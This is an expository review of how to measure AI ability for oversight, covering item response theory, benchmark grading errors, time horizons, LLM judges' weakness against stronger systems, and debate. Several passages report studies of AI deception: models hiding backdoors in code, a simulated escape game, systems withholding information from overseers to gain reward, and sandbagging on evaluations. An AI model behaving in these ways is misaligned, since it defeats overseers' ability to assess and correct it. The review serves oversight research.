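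Modeling two abilities instead of one improves accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, so one ability predicts most individual answers nearly as well. But it predicts less well what a larger model will do. A single estimate would rise with model size, so an overseer who relied on it would expect progress on reachability problems, even though the ability those problems mostly depend on had barely improved.

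An intervention supports separating the two abilities. When Huang and colleagues gave one model a verified list of the situations a plan could reach, its accuracy on reachability problems rose from 56.9% to 70.0%, and only the second of its two estimated abilities rose. However, the list did not help with problems about landmarks, the steps that every successful plan must pass through, even though these problems also depend mainly on the second ability. The study included no proprietary models, and eleven models are few for estimating the properties of 1,040 items, even when each model answers under several conditions.

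### Items that fail together

A shared cause other than ability can make a system fail many items at once. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00" for the same question. A system that writes prices with cents will fail every such item, however good its arithmetic. About 8.8% of the items had errors of some kind, and the paper reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second of eleven models after they were removed. Removing 8.8% of the items could raise DeepSeek-R1's score from 80.9% to at most 88.7%, but the reported new score is 94.6%, so something else must have contributed to the rise.

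Dependence between items also makes an estimate look more precise than it is. The earlier standard error of 0.40 logits for 25 matched items was calculated by assuming the items were independent. If the items fall into five groups, and the system always passes or fails all the items in a group together, they contain only as much information as five items, and the true standard error is 0.89.

Jo and Wilson argue that benchmarks have this problem because of how they are built. The same few people usually write all the questions and word each one only one way, so a system that handles their style badly will lose marks throughout.

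### What rewording does to an estimate

Jo and Wilson tested how much wording matters by giving seven small open-weight models eight sets of questions, in the original wording and in 20 variants of each question. The variants changed the phrasing of the instructions and the order of the answer choices but kept the meaning. Accuracy on the original wording differed from average accuracy on the variants by up to 15 percentage points. Starting from a pass rate of 50%, a 15-point increase is about 0.62 logits, as large as the gap between systems A and B in the earlier example.

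The differences went in both directions, so an overseer cannot correct for them by adding a constant. On a rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower on the original wording than its average over the variants, while a Qwen model and a Gemma model scored higher. On questions about causes, smaller Qwen and Gemma models beat larger ones from the same families on the original wording, but lost to them once Jo and Wilson averaged over the variants. The effect was generally smaller for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, at roughly 0 to 8 points on one of two datasets. Those two models are well behind the current frontier, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

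Jo and Wilson built an adaptive test that accounts for differences in wording. It chooses questions in the usual way, but puts each one to the system in 20 wordings and updates the ability estimate from the average result. It stops when another question reduces the standard error by less than 0.0001.

The method assumes that the effects of wording cancel out over all the natural ways to ask a question. Nobody can check this, because nobody knows the full range of natural wordings. The test also counts 20 wordings as 20 separate pieces of evidence, which makes the standard error about 4.5 times smaller than a single wording would give. That error is too small if a system that lacks a fact misses the question however the tester phrases it.

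A system's ability can also change when developers update it or when it learns from earlier items that remain in its context. Truong, Goodman and colleagues propose estimating the trajectory of such a system's ability, since a single estimate may soon be out of date.

### Theories of capability

Jo and Wilson explain that most benchmark averages implicitly rely on classical test theory, which treats a score as a true value plus random error. Item response theory is one alternative, while cognitive diagnostic models are another that replaces the ability scale with a list of skills. For instance, the sum 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, and the model allows some chance that a system with both skills will slip and that one missing at least one of them will guess correctly. Bayesian network models add links between skills, so that weakness in one can explain weakness in another.

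The choice of model changes the ability estimates even when the answers stay the same. The AI systems Jo and Wilson tested did badly at recommending similar films. Their cognitive diagnostic model could account for this only by lowering its estimate of social reasoning. Their Bayesian network included a separate skill called world knowledge, attributed many of the failures to it, and gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning. The answers alone did not determine which explanation was right, because the researchers had decided in advance which skills each task required.

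A theory made for people can fail for machines. For example, a student's slow answer may be a sign of effort, but a language model may answer slowly because its server is busy. Jo and Wilson suggest measuring the computation a system allocates to an item, and correcting for hardware and settings. They also advise evaluators to repeat an analysis under a second plausible theory and report any conclusion that changes.

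### The language model and its scaffold

Many systems that overseers judge are agents, which combine a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability into two parts:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty))

If a language model has an ability of 1.0 logits and its scaffold adds 0.5, the agent passes a task of difficulty 1.5 half the time. A scaffold that adds one more logit raises this to 73%. The formula implies that the better scaffold adds the same number of logits to every language model.

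Ge and colleagues tested it on coding agents. They held out agents whose language model and scaffold each appeared in the rest of the data, but never together, and predicted which tasks these agents would pass. The table shows how often the method gave a randomly chosen pass a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Prediction based on | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
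|---|---|---|
| The task's average pass rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Item response theory fitted to all results, including those held out | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The sum closed 80% of the gap between the first and last rows on one benchmark and 88% on the other. It was also a useful starting point for adaptive testing. Before a new agent had attempted any task, the predicted ability was off by 0.79 on average. A test with randomly chosen tasks needed about ten tasks to get that close. After about 40 tasks, the starting point no longer mattered.

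Predictions for a whole new benchmark were much weaker, at 0.696 and 0.743 for the best method, because the difficulty of its tasks was unknown too. The method also cannot make predictions for a new language model or a new scaffold. Ge and colleagues warn that the sum may stop working as developers train models together with their own scaffolds. Even while it works, an ability estimate applies only to a particular combination of language model and scaffold. A developer can make an agent more able by releasing a better scaffold, without changing the language model that an overseer has already approved.

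### Whose difficulty?

Difficulty estimated from AI results measures how hard items are for AI systems, and people may find different items hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared difficulty for AI systems with difficulty for people. They fitted the Rasch model to published results from more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets. The accuracy of the Qwen3 models, which were not used in the fitting, also fell steadily from the easiest items to the hardest. This gives some support to the assumption of representative systems, at least among language models of broadly similar design.

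The questions' difficulty for AI systems mostly correlated weakly with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems, but on another dataset the correlation for the same measure was −0.28. None of these measures records how often people fail a question, so the comparison shows that common proxies are poor guides to AI difficulty, but not whether people and AI systems fail the same questions.

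Kordi and colleagues also sorted each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Improvements were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the gap grew. Sometimes training on hard items made a model worse at easy ones. This fits poorly with a single ability number, because in the Rasch model anything that raises a system's chance of solving hard items must also raise its chance of solving easy ones. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and were trained on one tenth of a dataset at a time, so the result may not apply to a developer's full training run. Still, an overseer who has seen a system solve very hard problems should check that it can solve easy ones before relying on it for them.

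### Difficulty in human time

The evaluation nonprofit METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve for each AI system relating its chance of success to human time. The system's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half, so it expresses the system's ability in hours.

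*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a time horizon of about one working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update also reports that its staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers therefore doesn't carry over to work that depends on judgement.

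Even among checkable tasks, human time accounts for only part of the difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time fully determined difficulty, GPT-5 would have passed each of these tasks in roughly half of its attempts.

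A single horizon can also hide differences in reliability. In the figures that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* copied from METR's data in October, Claude Opus 4.6 had a longer 50% horizon than Gemini 3.1 Pro (12.0 hours against 6.4) but a shorter 80% horizon (70 minutes against 90). The margins of error overlap, so the reversal may be chance, but a model with one ability number per system could not represent it.

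Equal steps in human time also do not correspond to equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. A system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

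The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So time horizons are better evidence of how fast AI systems are improving than of how long a task any one of them can handle.

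### Difficulty without test takers

Estimates based on human or AI results run out when nobody can solve the item. *Artificiality's First Exam* proposes to calculate difficulty from the item itself, using algorithmic information theory, which measures how short a description of something can be. The items are sequences to continue, such as a list of countries that begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia. A fixed language model, the reference machine, gets the visible terms and a hint, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The difficulty is the lowest value, over all hints that lead the reference machine to the right continuation, of

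difficulty = −log₂ P(hint, given the visible terms) + log₂(tokens the reference machine needs)

Difficulty is measured in bits. If the reference machine gives the best hint a probability of about one in a million (20 bits) and needs 1,024 tokens to reach the answer (10 bits), the difficulty is 30 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of finding the answer by systematic search. This measure adapts one by the computer scientist Leonid Levin.

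A small reference machine can certify an item that it could never solve alone, because the test's author knows the rule and can supply the hint. Of 151 generated items, 51 passed every check. Difficulty correlated with success at −0.79 across twelve language models. For the ten models that are also in the Epoch Capabilities Index, ability on this scale correlated with ability on the index at 0.76. The strongest model's predicted pass rate was already below a third at 190 bits, and the hardest item was 380 bits, so the scale has room for stronger systems.

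Simpler quantities did nearly as well. Leaving out the token count gave a correlation of −0.78, and the improbability of the visible terms alone gave −0.68. The calculated value is only an upper limit on difficulty, since a better hint may exist that nobody tried. It also depends on the reference machine. Using a smaller model from the same family certified only 32 items and tended to give them higher difficulty values. The method only covers sequences so far, so it can't yet measure how hard it is to fix a bug or break into a network.

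### When one number is good enough

A flawed ability estimate may still be better than none. In Huang and colleagues' data, a single ability estimate predicted 84.7% of the held-out answers, and Ge and colleagues' simple sum came close to the best result available to a model of its type. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that benchmarks are engineering tools, and that a rough number is fine if it helps developers improve their systems quickly. They accept such uses but object when people later treat the same number as a scientific measurement.

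One number works well when the future tasks resemble the test. Suppose a test is half coding and half planning, and every item has a difficulty of 1 on the one skill it needs:

| System | Coding ability | Planning ability | Passes on coding | Passes on planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Y | 3 | −1 | 88% | 12% | 50% |

A Rasch model with one ability gives X and Y the same estimate. That estimate correctly predicts how many items each will pass on another test with the same mix, and it would be adequate for ranking general-purpose systems or choosing the next item in an adaptive test. But it badly mispredicts performance on a job that consists only of coding, where Y will pass 88% of tasks and X only half.

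Restricting a system because of a dangerous skill is one such case. If the first skill were breaking into computer networks, an overseer with only the overall estimate would place the same restrictions on X and Y, even though Y's odds of success at it are more than seven times as high. The overseer needs a separate scale for the dangerous skill, with its own calibrated items.

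## Does the system's ability change how far the overseer's verdict can be trusted?

The methods described so far start from a table of passes and failures, and they assume that every mark in it is right. That is reasonable when an answer key or a program does the marking. Much of the work that AI systems do has no key, so a person or an AI judge has to read the answer and decide. Two rates describe how well an overseer does this:

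- **True positive rate:** the share of correct answers that the overseer accepts.
- **True negative rate:** the share of wrong answers that the overseer rejects.

An overseer who accepts everything has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 0%, so neither rate means much alone. Their average, called balanced accuracy, is 50% for an overseer who guesses.

These rates depend on both the overseer and the system whose answers it is reading.

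### Fifteen models judging one another

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 14 open-weight language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each as both a system and an AI judge. They drew 2,347 mathematics questions, 1,196 general-knowledge questions and 901 questions on reasoning in ordinary language from 12 benchmarks. Each system answered every question 64 times, and the average pass rate across systems served as the measure of a question's difficulty. For each question, the judges read eight answers from each system, four right and four wrong where possible. They had no answer key and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

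Harder questions lowered the true positive rate but had no consistent effect on the true negative rate. The judges' written reasoning suggests that this happens because a judge often solves the problem itself and compares the two answers. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. A small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, acting as the judge, got 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a solving mistake like this one.

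As systems got stronger, judges accepted a slightly larger share of their correct answers but rejected a much smaller share of their wrong ones. The judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend in all three subjects.

On average, judges that were better at solving problems were also better at judging, but the relationship depended on the difficulty of the problems. On questions of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own pass rate. On hard mathematics, accuracy levelled off at around 65%. On the easiest questions, judges that could solve nearly everything still differed in how well they spotted other models' mistakes.

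Some judges did worse than guessing on hard reasoning questions with only a few options. Suppose a judge always picks a wrong option out of three and accepts only answers that match its own. It will reject every correct answer and accept about half of the wrong ones, giving a balanced accuracy of 25%.

These patterns affect anyone who uses a judge to filter answers. Gemma2-27B outscored Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points on fairly easy mathematics problems. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes.

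### Why are a strong system's errors harder to catch?

Zhou and colleagues largely ruled out the explanation that strong systems get only hard questions wrong, and that wrong answers to hard questions are difficult to spot. They compared true negative rates only on questions that every system had got wrong at least once, with one wrong answer per system for each question.

The researchers' explanation is that strong systems make subtler errors. They had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes and missing final answers, and found these flaws less often in answers from stronger systems. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the chance that two numbers drawn from the first six primes have an even sum. It noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, later counted that case as even, and concluded that the sum is always even. The judge rejected this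 answer. However, GPT-4.1-mini is itself an AI judge, so it may also overlook mistakes in well-written solutions.

Some evidence counts against a general link between a system's ability and the subtlety of its flaws. Engels and colleagues had language models hide backdoors in programs and had other models try to find them. The more capable models produced more working backdoors, but these were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models. However, deliberate flaws may behave differently from unintentional ones, and many of these backdoors were obvious to humans.

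Judges may also miss errors that they would have made themselves. The fall from 68% to 17% compares a Llama model with a Qwen model, and the judge was another Qwen model, so some of the fall may come from the judge's similarity to the second model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on medical questions about images by having every model judge wrong answers from every model, including itself, without being told which had written them. Models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after the analysis allowed for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each system's errors were. Models therefore do favour their own errors, but that can't explain why judges from several developers all did worse on the stronger systems.

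Models from different developers may still share blind spots. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated checking, cites a finding that the votes of nine frontier AI judges count as only about two independent votes.

The third explanation is that some of the strong system's "errors" were correct answers to questions with a faulty key. A judge that accepted such an answer would be right, but the experiment would count the judge's verdict as a mistake. Zhou and colleagues used several programs and two language models to avoid marking correct answers wrong because of their format. These checks compared answers with the key, so they couldn't find errors in the key. GSM8K, whose faulty items came up earlier, supplied 600 of the mathematics questions. A strong system fails few of the sound items in such a set, so the faulty ones could make up a large share of its apparent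 failures.

We can calculate how common faulty keys would have to be to explain the whole fall. Suppose the judge really rejects 68% of wrong answers from both systems and accepts 95% of correct ones. If a share f of the strong system's apparent errors are actually correct, the measured true negative rate is

0.68 × (1 − f) + 0.05 × f

This equals 0.17 only if f is about 81%. Faulty keys probably make the fall look larger than it is, but they are unlikely to account for four fifths of the strong system's errors on a set that also includes olympiad problems.

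Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models that reason at length before giving a verdict, with the larger Qwen3-235B, and with two other sets of instructions. Each time, the true negative rate fell as the system's ability rose, though for the reasoning models it fell only to a middling level, not a very low one.

All of these models are far behind today's frontier, and newer judges can do much better. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, GPT-5 accepted 86% of correct solutions and rejected 94% of wrong ones, while weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. We therefore shouldn't expect every judge to have a true negative rate of 17% when the system is capable. These are overall figures, though, so they don't show how much GPT-5's true negative rate would fall if the system got stronger.

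### What is an acceptance worth?

When an overseer accepts an answer, the odds that it is correct change by a fixed factor:

odds after acceptance = odds before × true positive rate / (1 − true negative rate)

This is Bayes' rule. The table applies it to Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on the weak system (Llama-3.1-8B) and the strong one (Qwen3-32B), assuming a true positive rate of 95% for both:

| | Weak system | Strong system |
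|---|---|---|
| True negative rate | 68% | 17% |
| An acceptance multiplies the odds by | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Chance of being correct after acceptance, if it was 60% before | 82% | 63% |
| Chance of being correct after acceptance, if it was 90% before | 96% | 91% |
| A rejection divides the odds by | 13.6 | 3.4 |
| Chance of being correct after rejection, if it was 60% before | 10% | 31% |

An acceptance hardly changes what the overseer should believe about the strong system's answer. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, the multiplier would rise only to 1.2. Confidence in an accepted answer must come almost entirely from what the overseer already knew about the system's ability and the question's difficulty. Rejections are more useful because this judge rarely rejects anything the strong system writes.

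In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer before the verdict equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. An acceptance adds 1.09 logits for the weak system and 0.14 for the strong one. For the strong system, it therefore raises the odds about as much as learning that the question was 0.14 logits easier than expected.

This calculation works only if the judge gave its verdict without considering the system's reputation. Otherwise the overseer counts the same belief about ability twice.

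Asking the judge again may not help. Suppose the judge has an 83% chance of accepting each of the strong system's wrong answers, independently every time. Requiring ten acceptances in a row would let through only 16% of wrong answers, but it would also reject 40% of correct ones. If the judge instead always accepted the same 83% of wrong answers and always rejected the rest, repetition would catch nothing new, and the multiplier could never exceed 1.2. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the range between these cases by giving each wrong answer its own chance of acceptance. Wrong answers with a chance near 100% are blind spots. Using several judges from the same family doesn't remove the blind spots that family shares.

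### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's mistakes

An overseer who knows a judge's error rates can work back from the share of answers it accepts to the share that are correct:

share correct = (share accepted − (1 − true negative rate)) / (true positive rate − (1 − true negative rate))

Suppose the strong system is right 60% of the time. The judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and 83% of its wrong ones, so it accepts 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.83, or about 90%, of all its answers. The correction recovers the true figure:

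(0.902 − 0.83) / (0.95 − 0.83) = 60%

But suppose the overseer measured the judge's error rates on the weak system and reuses them:

(0.902 − 0.32) / (0.95 − 0.32) = 92%

The corrected figure is further from the truth than the raw one. It would also look trustworthy, because the overseer did check the judge against known answers, but used the wrong system's responses. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* draws the same practical conclusion, that one must measure false acceptances on the system's own errors rather than on artificial errors or another system's.

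Even with the right error rates, the estimate is imprecise when the judge barely separates correct answers from wrong ones. The denominator is 0.12 for the strong system, so an error of one percentage point in the share accepted moves the estimate by more than eight points. With 1,000 judged answers, sampling alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 8 points. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates makes it larger.

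*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. The method combines a small set of answers marked by people with a much larger set marked only by the judge, both from the same system. It also limits the judge's error rates to a range that the human marks make plausible, which prevents wild estimates when there are few human marks. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. This makes better use of the human marks, but the overseer still needs new ones for each system.

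### Strict judges and able judges

A judge can have a low true negative rate because it is lenient or because it can't tell good answers from bad. Item response theory can separate these causes by giving each judge a severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits such a model to ratings of summaries, separately for human and AI raters. The logarithm of the odds that a rater gives the next higher rating, rather than the current one, is

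quality − severity − strictness of the criterion − threshold for the higher rating

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, this reduces to the Rasch model, with the answer's quality in place of ability and the judge's severity in place of difficulty. If one judge accepts an answer 73% of the time, a judge one logit more severe accepts it 50% of the time.

Making a judge stricter means it accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more correct ones, and it doesn't widen the gap in quality the judge finds between them. In the running example, the judge accepts 95% of the strong system's correct answers and 83% of its wrong ones, so it rates them only 1.4 logits apart, compared with 3.7 logits for the weak system. Suppose the overseer tells the judge to be stricter, until it rejects 68% of the strong system's wrong answers, as it already does for the weak system. This takes a 2.3-logit increase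 in severity, and if all the correct answers are equally good, the judge will now accept only 65% of them.

Severity matters most when different judges have marked different systems, because a lenient judge then makes a system look more able than it is. As with items, an analyst can put judges on one scale only if they have marked some of the same answers. *Rating the Raters* (2026) puts comments, questions and raters on one logit scale, using people's ratings of hateful comments. It treats poor fit as information about the raters or the questions, not as a reason to adopt a more flexible model. A judge that was strict with one system and lenient with another would fit poorly, because the model gives each judge a single severity.

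Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose checking a judge in two stages. They first add typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to the judge's instructions and check whether its measurements stay consistent. If they do, they compare the judge's estimates of quality with estimates from human ratings, which can reveal that the judge is systematically lenient or uses too narrow a range. A judge that is fooled every time by a fluent wrong answer would pass the first stage. It could also pass the second, because that stage compares the overall spread of the estimates and doesn't match them answer by answer.

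The judge's own ability can be estimated in the same way as a system's, if someone knows the right verdicts. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open-weight models grade students' answers to science questions, using five labels such as "correct" and "contradictory". They treated the graders as the systems being tested and each student's answer as an item with its own grading difficulty. Their statistical model also allowed for each grader being unusually good or bad at particular questions.

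As answers became harder to grade, accuracy fell much more steeply for some graders than for others. On the hardest fifth of the answers in one dataset, Gemma-3-12B chose the right label 16.6% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 2.1%. Both are below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the hardest answers are by definition the ones that these graders got wrong. Graders whose accuracy fell more steeply on this dataset also tended to show a steeper fall on a second one (correlation 0.84). A grader's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on hard answers, and a strong system's wrong answers seem to be hard to grade.

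### A judge no more accurate than the system

Newly released systems are often better than any available judge. The usual plan is to have a judge mark thousands of answers, have an expert mark a few hundred of them, and use the expert's marks to correct the judge's bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much expert work this can save.

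Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true marks. Even with unlimited free verdicts, the best unbiased method is worth no more than multiplying the number of expert marks by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

The theorem applies to judges whose verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the system's answers are. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 1/2, so the multiplier is at most 2. An evaluator who needed 1,000 expert marks without the judge would still need at least 500 with it.

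Such a judge is no more accurate than one that approves everything. If a system is right 99% of the time, blanket approval is also right 99% of the time. The judge's verdicts can still be informative. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge flags all 10 along with 10 correct ones. Its verdicts are right 99% of the time, as often as the system's answers, and the multiplier is 1.98, almost the maximum.

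Most judges fall well short of that. In the running example, where the strong system is right 60% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts would be right 64% of the time, slightly too often for the theorem to apply. Yet the formula gives a multiplier of only 1.04, so unlimited verdicts would save about 4% of the expert marks. With the error rates for the weak system, the multiplier would be 1.82. Dorner and colleagues also found multipliers below 2, often far below, on two benchmarks, except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

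Without any correction, a judge can even reverse a ranking. Take 100 yes-or-no questions, and a judge that marks each answer by comparing it with its own:

| | Correct answers | Answers that match the judge's |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | – |
| System P: right on the judge's 80 and 5 more | 85 | 95 |
| System Q: right on the judge's 80 and 15 more | 95 | 85 |

A system loses marks each time it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that if every system is right on all the questions the judge gets right, the judge ranks the systems in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. Real systems don't fully meet this condition, but when Llama-3 70B judged ten leading models on MMLU, it got their order badly wrong despite being 79% accurate itself.

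A judge that often agrees with experts can still rank systems wrongly. If it agrees with experts on 85% of answers, it could overstate one system's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15, so its ranking is only reliable for systems more than 30 points apart. Leading systems are usually a few points apart.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum multiplier doubles to 4. Training a specialised judge can help for the same reason. The theorem also applies only to estimating an average score, so a judge may still be useful on a single answer, for example by pointing out a mistake that an expert can then confirm.

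### Is it enough for the overseer to be abler?

Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why using an overseer more able than the system may not be enough when the overseer's rating is also the system's reward. For the system to have the right incentive, the rating must estimate the action's value as well as the system could with everything available to it. A more able overseer can still lack information that went into producing the action. For example, if a system copies most of an essay from an obscure book, even an overseer that is a far better writer can't detect the copying without finding the book.

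*Informed oversight* considers showing the overseer the system's thought processes as well as its action. The overseer would then have the same information as the system, but would need some understanding of how the system thinks. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses another idea, proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, of training the system to explain each action and rewarding it for both the overseer's rating and how informative the explanation is. Saunders objects that these two goals conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the rating. In the case of the copied essay, a system could get more reward by leaving the book out of its explanation.

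To judge whether its verdict is trustworthy, an overseer needs to consider both the system's ability and what the system had access to that the overseer did not.

### How the ability gap affects oversight

Engels and colleagues measured the effect of an ability gap in four games between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. They scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess:

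P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((system's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

The Elo model is the Rasch model in different units, with 400 Elo points equal to about 2.3 logits. An overseer rated 400 points below the system in the game wins about 9% of the time.

Each model got one rating for overseeing and another for evading oversight in each game. Engels and colleagues then related these to general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expected skill in a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it plays as well as possible. The fitted lines gave these chances of success against a system 400 points ahead in general ability:

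| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely better than a coin toss. All four figures allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. With a single stage, the chances would be the same or lower.

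Similar gaps in general ability can have different causes and remedies in different games. In debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at misleading a judge, so a better judge helps. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. An overseer therefore needs to know how good the system is at the particular kind of deception, as well as its general ability.

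The percentages are rough because they were calculated by extending straight lines fitted to models from early 2025 and treating the stages as independent. The models deceived only because their instructions told them to.

### Debate with a weak judge

A weaker judge might do better with help from a stronger model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A strong model answered each problem and argued for its answer. In the debates, a critic using the same model also told the judge whether it agreed and why. The judge was given only the first model's answer and argument in the comparison condition, called consultancy.

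The results are in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones:

| Task | Strong model (problems solved) | Judge (problems solved) | Change in the judge's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
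| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairs. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure.

The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the pattern. On code, debate helped a judge that was 9 points behind the strong model, but not one that was 13 points behind. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% without a critic, but in only 16–31%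 with one. Each of the five pairs met both conditions or neither, so we can't tell whether either would be enough alone.

The critic's first statement produced all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument added nothing. An overseer can therefore get the same benefit from one independent critique, at least when judging a finished answer. The results could differ when the verdicts are used to train systems.

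Debate mostly reduced wrongful acceptances, the problem that strong systems cause. In the successful pairs, the judge's true negative rate rose by 7 to 10 percentage points and its true positive rate barely changed. If Qwen2.5-72B's true negative rate on the strong system in the running example rose by 10 points, an acceptance would multiply the odds by 1.3 instead of 1.1, so the overseer would still depend mainly on prior knowledge of the system's ability. A judge that started with a higher true negative rate would benefit more. At 80%, a 10-point gain would double the multiplier from 4.75 to 9.5.

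When the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers, as one would expect if a model shares blind spots with a copy of itself. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. That check requires problems with known answers. They hope debate will also help with work that has no answer key, such as research proposals, but they have not tested it there.

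## When a system fails, can the overseer tell whether it could not or would not?

An overseer can mark every answer correctly and still not know why the system got some wrong. The system may have lacked the ability, or it may have been sandbagging, which usually means deliberately holding back on an evaluation but can mean any deliberate change of behaviour on one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that a model could hide dangerous capabilities this way, and that its developer might then release it with too few safeguards. Developers may also have a motive to hide what a model can do, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses the same word for those who understate its abilities, for instance to avoid safety regulation.

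A failure is suspicious only if the overseer had reason to expect a pass. In the Rasch model, a system with ability 2 fails items of difficulty 2 half the time, so it fails three in a row one time in eight, which is unremarkable. A system with ability 5 fails each of these items about 5% of the time, so it fails three in a row about once in 9,400 attempts, which is very hard to put down to bad luck.

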